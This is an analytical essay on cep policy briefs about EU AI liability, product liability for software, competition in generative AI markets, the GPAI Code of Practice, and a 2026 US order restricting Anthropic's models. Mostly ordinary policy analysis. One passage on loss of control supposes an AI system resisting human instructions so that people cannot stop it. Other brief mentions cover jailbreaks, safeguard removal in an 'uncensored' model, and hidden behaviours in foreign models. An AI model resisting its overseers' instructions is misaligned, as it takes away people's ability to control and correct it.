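EU law already lets courts order disclosure in several fields, including claims against cartels, but the AILD was new in offering it to people who had not yet sued. Kullas and Harta accepted that an early look at the evidence can prevent hopeless lawsuits, but they considered the rule a disproportionate intrusion on national procedure. Germany has chosen to allow disclosure before a lawsuit in cartel cases, and they argued that other countries should be free not to. They also feared that a competitor could invent a claim to get information about a rival's product, because the AILD did not define a "plausible" claim and a request for disclosure carries less financial risk than a lawsuit.

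This objection conflicts with the economic half of their brief, where they praised disclosure for helping injured people find out whom to sue and how likely they are to win. Both benefits depend largely on getting the evidence before suing. Without the rule, the job applicant would have those benefits only in countries that chose to offer them. The rule could be misused, but defining plausibility more clearly would have been a milder remedy than deleting it. For similar reasons of national autonomy, Kullas and Harta wanted to let each country choose any effective sanction for withholding evidence, and the presumption of a breach could have been one option.

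Their other procedural complaint was that only claimants could request disclosure. They considered this a violation of the equality of arms, part of the right to a fair trial. In the hiring case, the provider might suspect that the applicant had turned down an equally good job and so lost nothing, but it could not use the AILD to obtain the letters that would prove it. Under the AILD, it was even up to defendants to show what evidence and expertise the claimant could reasonably access, which the claimant knows far better. This criticism seems fair, and it would have been easy to meet, since the EU's rules on cartel damages already allow requests from both sides.

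### Product liability for software

cep's lawyer Lukas Harta had examined the other proposal a year earlier with the economist Marco Mazzone. Harta and Mazzone (2023), in *Product Liability*, cepPolicyBrief 2/2023, approved of its three main changes for digital products. Suppose that a faulty update to a smart heating system lets a pipe freeze and burst, causing €550 of damage to the owner's home. Under the old law it was disputed whether software was a product at all. The manufacturer could also argue that the defect arose only after the system had left the factory. If the owner won anyway, the compensation would be €50, because the first €500 of property damage did not count.

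The proposal classified software as a product and dropped the threshold. It also made manufacturers liable for defects that arise after sale from updates they control or from a lack of necessary safety updates. Harta and Mazzone thought these changes would improve legal certainty and give manufacturers more reason to make products safe. They expected some additional lawsuits at first but no large, lasting increase, since claimants still have to meet the other conditions.

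The cep concluded that liability was unlikely to reduce digital innovation. It acknowledged that liability makes new products more expensive to develop and may keep some useful ones off the market if the risk is too great. For vaccines, it thought the state must take over part of the risk. But it also cited evidence that product liability leads companies to spend more on research and development. It expected manufacturers to pass higher insurance and development costs on to customers, but did not estimate how much prices would rise. Ordoliberals consider some increase desirable because the price of a risky product then includes the cost of the harm it causes.

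Their economic criticism concerned how long manufacturers would be responsible for updates. The PLD proposal implied up to ten years, while the proposed Cyber Resilience Act required at most five. Android phone makers provided security updates for three to four years on average. "We plead for uniform regulations", Harta said in cep's summary.

The proposed Product Liability Directive let courts order the disclosure of evidence once somebody had sued, and it barred member states from going further. Harta and Mazzone considered a single EU procedure disproportionate, because they saw no sign that differences between countries had caused problems under the cartel rules, where Germany lets people request evidence before suing and Austria only afterwards. They also wanted defendants to have the same right to request evidence as claimants.

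cep called the EU's competence for the revised Product Liability Directive "unproblematic" because product liability has been a matter of EU law since 1985 and only the EU can change its own law. This reasoning supports changes to the definition of a product or the €500 threshold, but it is weaker for the new rules on disclosure and proof. The old directive did not contain such rules, and they have no more effect on whether a product can be sold than those in the proposed AI Liability Directive did. One can defend the difference by treating the new rules as an addition to a claim that the EU has already harmonised, but cep did not make that argument, even though Harta co-wrote both briefs.

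### What happened to the two proposals

The AILD was on hold until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, had criticised EU regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the directive's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

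cep seems to have published no response. The withdrawal removed a law that cep thought the EU might have no power to pass, along with a presumption that it thought injured people needed. That put cep between the two camps in Parliament. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, rejected the whole text and welcomed the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. The committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal, records. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led Parliament's work on it, called the plan to withdraw it a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

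The rejected job applicant has to rely on national law. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but not to the provider's training records or to damages, and the PLD does not cover lost income alone. For such an applicant, the German digital industry association Bitkom was wrong to tell heise online (*EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*) that the AI Act and the product liability rules already gave enough legal certainty.

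Others wanted the EU to go further than the AILD. A 2024 study by Parliament's research service proposed replacing it with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state. In 2025 the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, in another study for Parliament, called for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible. The applicant would then need neither proof nor a presumption of fault, though a company that had done everything right might still have to pay. cep never assessed this option for AI in general. It accepts strict liability for manufacturers, so it would hardly object to the principle, but a common EU rule on who pays would change national law much more than the rules of evidence that cep opposed. Such a rule might nevertheless be easier to justify under Article 114, because it would leave fewer differences between national laws.

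The revised PLD, adopted as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, kept the changes cep had welcomed on software, updates and the €500 threshold. It also lets defendants request evidence from claimants, as cep had asked, and leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. Full harmonisation remains the general rule. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer, which can affect companies that fine-tune AI models.

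Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its act in October and that the new rules apply from 9 December. The act is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Disclosure remained controversial to the end. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) began its statement on the bill, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), by demanding that the rules on evidence preserve procedural fairness. German courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

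## General-purpose AI: competition policy and the Code of Practice

cep thinks that competition, like liability, can make AI companies more careful, since customers can leave a careless company for a better one. While the EU was completing the AI Act, Küsters and Vöpel (2024), in *Weniger KI-Risiken durch mehr Wettbewerb* ("Fewer AI risks through more competition"), applied this idea to general-purpose AI (GPAI), such as large language models. They wanted the EU to apply the Act quickly. But they considered regulation alone a second-best solution, and also called for tougher competition policy, clearer liability and international agreements on open-source AI.

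### Does competition make AI safer?

Küsters and Vöpel argue that because training a large model is very expensive and serving one more customer costs little, the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Chips, data and experts are also scarce. Start-ups therefore ally themselves with large technology companies, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, and a handful of firms come to control the market. Each expects the winner to take nearly everything. According to Küsters and Vöpel, these firms concentrate on winning the race and neglect what customers need, which leads them to release products too early. Customers can't punish this because they have few alternatives. The companies may also expect governments to step in if something goes badly wrong, leaving them with only part of the risk.

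The main examples are from early 2023. Microsoft built ChatGPT's technology into its search engine Bing, which produced errors and bizarre answers. Google released its chatbot Bard, which made a factual mistake in its first public demonstration, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Both companies clearly rushed, but Google had dominated search for years without releasing a chatbot and hurried only once it faced a serious competitor.

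More competitors can make the problem worse. Suppose a company with a finished model is considering six more months of safety tests, and each competitor has a 20% chance of releasing a similar model in that time. With one competitor, the company has an 80% chance of still being first after the tests. With five, the chance is 33%. Each extra competitor therefore makes testing more costly if the first company gets most of the profit, but hardly matters if coming second is nearly as profitable. Competition policy is therefore likely to reduce the rush if it makes it easy for customers to switch later, but it could increase the rush if it only brings more companies into the race.

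Küsters and Vöpel also think that existential risk, such as the theoretical danger that a superintelligent AI wipes out or subjugates humanity, is higher when a few large companies compete than under a monopoly or with many small companies. They compare this to the "inverted U", a finding in economics that innovation is highest at a medium level of competition. But that research measured innovation and did not examine accidents. They also expect more competition to bring both more safety and more innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the inverted U, because moving away from the middle of the curve would reduce innovation.

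The other half of Küsters and Vöpel's argument is that careful companies have an incentive to show that they are careful, and that well-informed customers will choose them. Customer choice could work for a chatbot that invents facts, because the customer suffers from the mistakes. It would do much less to stop a model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon, since a customer gains almost nothing by paying extra for a model that refuses. Liability would have to deal with such cases, and Küsters and Vöpel say little about how.

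Less than seven weeks later, cep was more cautious. Küsters and Kullas (2024), in *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that competition can play "a dual role" in existential risk. It may encourage companies to compete on safety, but it may also speed up AI so much that regulators can't keep up. They left open whether more competition would slow the AI race. They advised the Commission to prioritise cases where a company's conduct both restricts competition and increases wider harms. This advice is better than the general theory because it can be judged case by case.

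Governments also race each other. In the negotiations on the AI Act in late 2023, France and Germany resisted strict rules for foundation models (then the common term for GPAI models) to protect their most promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Küsters and Vöpel, who did not join this resistance, treated it as an example of how governments go easy on national champions when they expect other governments to do the same. They wanted regulators to favour open models over closed ones and warned that a licensing system for AI developers would hold back competition. They also recommended international agreements to stop governments from undercutting each other. They called the current situation a Nash equilibrium, in which no government gains by changing course alone, but their decision table contains no payoffs, so it only illustrates this claim.

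### The supply chain for generative AI

Küsters and Kullas wrote their 2024 paper for a Commission consultation on competition in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They divided the supply chain into infrastructure (data and computing power), the training of foundation models, and applications. For each part, they asked whether size brings large advantages, whether customers find it hard to switch, and whether a scarce input keeps newcomers out. Küsters and Kullas (2026) repeated the analysis in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, where they confirmed some of their earlier conclusions and gave up an important one.

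| Part of the supply chain | cep's view in March 2024 | cep's view in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | No problem yet, but exclusive licences need watching | Slightly more concern, still moderate |
| Computing power | Too few suppliers, scarce chips, high switching costs | Still the most serious bottleneck |
| Foundation models | A "winner-takes-most" market led by OpenAI | Much more competitive than expected |
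| Applications | Microsoft and Google have a head start | More concern, especially about AI agents |

cep worries most about computing power because newcomers can't easily do without it. Nvidia makes most of the chips, and developers have built their software around its programming platform, CUDA, so changing supplier means rewriting a lot of code. Most start-ups rent chips from cloud companies, some of which also develop competing AI models. cep now also counts electricity as a scarce input, since only the largest companies can reliably secure enough for the biggest data centres.

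The figures are less dramatic than cep's wording. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% to 92%, but the upper figure comes from a report on graphics cards for PCs. Their other estimate, 80% to 90% of training chips, is more relevant. In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65% of the world market according to the 2024 paper and 63% according to the update. This share is large for three companies, but it isn't growing. Küsters and Kullas also acknowledge that Google's AI chips have become a credible alternative to Nvidia's.

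cep had expected OpenAI to stay ahead in foundation models in the short and medium term, but its own evidence was already mixed. The 2024 paper reproduced a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. OpenAI's best model scored 1253 points and Google's 1224. Under the ranking's formula, people would prefer OpenAI's model in only about 54% of direct comparisons, so no company appeared close to winning the market.

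By January 2026, Küsters and Kullas saw real competition between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, China's DeepSeek and others. They reported that Anthropic's Claude had 42% of the market for AI coding tools, twice OpenAI's share. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. On some benchmarks, the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% in a year. Küsters and Kullas did not ask what this competition means for safety. On the curve that Küsters and Vöpel proposed, a move from one dominant company to several strong ones could increase existential risk, because the risk is higher in the middle of the curve than under monopoly.

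Customers don't necessarily take advantage of better competition between models. Küsters and Kullas cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage although their average price was six times that of open ones. The study estimated that users worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. cep suspects that brand loyalty, poor information and switching costs keep customers with the expensive models. Switching costs seem the least likely explanation, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. The platform handles only about 1% of the market, so the worldwide estimate is very uncertain.

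Training data has become more expensive. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times at least $20 million a year, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, about $3,000 per work. Large AI companies can afford such sums more easily than newcomers, so stronger copyright protection may also protect companies already in the market. However, developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate.

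cep expects the next contest to be over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. A company that builds an agent into its sales or accounting may find it hard to replace. Something similar applies to private users whose chatbot has learned their habits over hundreds of conversations. Küsters and Kullas therefore suggest exploring a right to take one's conversation history to another provider. OpenAI, meanwhile, has begun to offer other companies' services inside ChatGPT, including travel booking and shopping, which gives it some of the power of an app store. cep had predicted this in 2024, and it was probably the best forecast in that paper.

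One of its legal claims has held up less well. In 2024, Küsters and Kullas treated Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral as a single "undertaking", EU competition law's term for companies that act as one economic unit. The British competition authority later found that Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed a large cloud contract with Oracle, and Microsoft has added Anthropic's models to its business products. Küsters and Kullas report all this in the update but still present Microsoft and OpenAI as an example of a single undertaking.

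### Faster enforcement

An antitrust case usually takes three to five years, and an AI market can change completely in that time. Küsters and Kullas want the Commission's competition department to assess AI markets every month, partly with automated tools, and to review large AI partnerships faster. Some expensive partnerships could count as mergers unless the companies show otherwise. Providers of the most powerful models would undergo an annual check of market concentration, which could trigger a wider inquiry.

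Küsters and Kullas cite a public dashboard that tracks downloads of open models as proof that monthly monitoring is feasible. But the dashboard doesn't cover chips, electricity or closed models, where they see most of the danger. Companies would have to supply those data. Faster monitoring also wouldn't shorten the stage of a case where the Commission has to prove its allegations and the company defends itself.

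The Digital Markets Act (DMA) could avoid some of these delays because its rules for the largest platforms apply in advance. In 2024 cep suggested using it against dominant cloud companies and extending it to foundation models. By 2026, Küsters and Kullas accepted that gaps in its coverage of AI left ordinary antitrust law as the main tool. They welcomed the five AI-related cases that the Commission opened within 22 days in late 2025. Three were DMA investigations into cloud computing. The others concerned Meta's exclusion of competing AI providers from WhatsApp's business service and Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI.

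Küsters and Kullas discuss a serious objection from their own free-market tradition. Hayek described competition as a process that discovers things no regulator could know in advance. DeepSeek's sudden success seems to support him, and so does cep's mistaken forecast about OpenAI. If the Commission had acted on that forecast in 2024, it might have intervened in a market that was about to become competitive on its own. Küsters and Kullas reply that new models can appear only as long as newcomers have access to chips, data and talent, and that this access is getting worse. The reply is convincing for chips, where one supplier has dominated for years. It is less convincing for applications, where they also want early action, because agents are about as new and unpredictable as foundation models were in 2024.

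They add that market power could spoil AI's benefits for workers. In a 2025 model by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, cheap AI first displaces workers and pushes down their wages. If the AI supplier has a monopoly, it can then raise its price somewhat without making it worthwhile for companies to rehire people. Consumer prices rise as a result, so the displaced workers face higher prices as well as lower wages.

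### GPAI duties and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

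The Code of Practice turns these general duties into concrete steps. It is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) distinguishes between the Code's baseline requirements for all GPAI providers and its safety and security requirements for models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code with about 1,000 participants in four working groups. cep belonged to Working Group 2, which dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks.

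cep thought the first draft was a solid basis. In its comments, Küsters (2024), in *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe*, asked for simpler compliance and practical examples for small firms, and for lighter reporting duties for open-source providers. The full text, also available in French as *Vers une gouvernance robuste de l'IA en Europe*, is franker about the trade-off. Exempting small providers from some rules would help competition, while helping them to comply with the same rules as everyone else would be safer, because a small provider's model can also be dangerous. Küsters did not choose between the two.

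The most useful comments were about cascading risks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people's behaviour changed so suddenly that predictive models trained on older data became unreliable, which affected credit scoring and even police deployment. If many banks and hospitals rely on the same GPAI model, one failure could spread similarly. Küsters wanted the Code to cover such chain reactions and to require providers to keep assessing a model after release, using data on how people interact with it.

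Küsters was much less interested in the risk of humans losing control of a powerful AI system. The comments suggest perhaps dropping "loss of control" from the list of risks as too speculative and focusing on explainability. Yet only ten months earlier, Küsters and Vöpel had used existential risk as an argument for competition policy. Explainability also wouldn't remove the risk, since people may understand why a system resists their instructions and still be unable to stop it.

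The safeguards cep proposed included mandatory system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Küsters had tested "ordoliberal" prompts with the researcher Manuel Wörsdörfer on two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2. The prompts made little difference to the standard version but clearly improved the ethical answers of an "uncensored" version without built-in safeguards. System prompts are easy to add, but anyone who downloads an open model to misuse it can delete them.

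By March 2025 cep's tone had changed. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters complained that the drafters had severely restricted external audits, removed explicit protection for whistleblowers and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. In cep's view, weak audit rules favour dominant companies, which can more easily do audits internally. Küsters also wanted thresholds for when a firm that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for its own purposes) becomes a provider with separate duties.

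Others shared part of this criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also thought whistleblower protection was weaker than in the first draft, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid outside assessment. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that providers could now choose whether to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

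The technology industry association CCIA made the opposite complaint. On its blog, Project DISCO, it argued that the third draft went beyond the AI Act and would put companies that signed it at a disadvantage. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) also concluded that the draft exceeded the Act's duties. Asking for too much is a risk for a voluntary code, because companies can refuse to sign it. CCIA and cep did agree that the rules on fine-tuning were unclear.

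The final Code of July 2025 met several of cep's demands. Providers must have independent outsiders evaluate their models with systemic risk, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must normally update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The Code mentions cascading effects as a possible feature of systemic risks and keeps loss of control among the four risks that all these providers must examine. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused because it thought the Code went far beyond the Act.

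The Commission dealt with fine-tuning in separate guidelines the same month, as it had promised when it published the third draft. As a rule, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which would cost roughly $14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour and 40% efficiency. A small firm that adapts the model to its customer service with 10²² operations would spend about $14,000 and stay far below the threshold.

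This gives small firms the clarity cep wanted under the AI Act, though the revised Product Liability Directive may still treat them as manufacturers. The threshold is also a weak indicator of danger, because removing a model's safeguards, as in the "uncensored" Llama 2, takes far less computing than training it. Küsters warned in 2024 that computing thresholds were an increasingly poor measure and suggested adding benchmarks and rankings such as Chatbot Arena. Tests of dangerous abilities would help, but Chatbot Arena mainly shows which answers people like.

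### The American order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order came just after the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

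The official reason for the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic’s Fable/Mythos 5*, Küsters called this justification "flimsy", because users can jailbreak every leading model to some extent, and saw the order mainly as a geopolitical signal. The paper argues that the order could drive European companies to Chinese open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off but which may contain censorship or hidden behaviours. It therefore recommends that Europe develop competitive models of its own, including open ones.

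The evidence for a political motive was thin. Küsters also mentioned an anonymous report that a group linked to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5. If true, this would make the security case much stronger. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argued that the order might have been misguided or disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted that Europe would suffer little short-term harm and would probably regain access, partly because the order also shut out foreign employees of American AI companies.

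Küsters's case for European alternatives doesn't depend on why access to a model is withdrawn, since a company that loses it overnight has the same problem whatever the motive. It would be enough for some companies to have a second supplier they could switch to, even if its model were somewhat worse. Küsters considers full technological self-sufficiency unrealistic. He names OpenEuroLLM, a European open-model project, as one possible alternative, but doesn't estimate what it would cost to make such models competitive.
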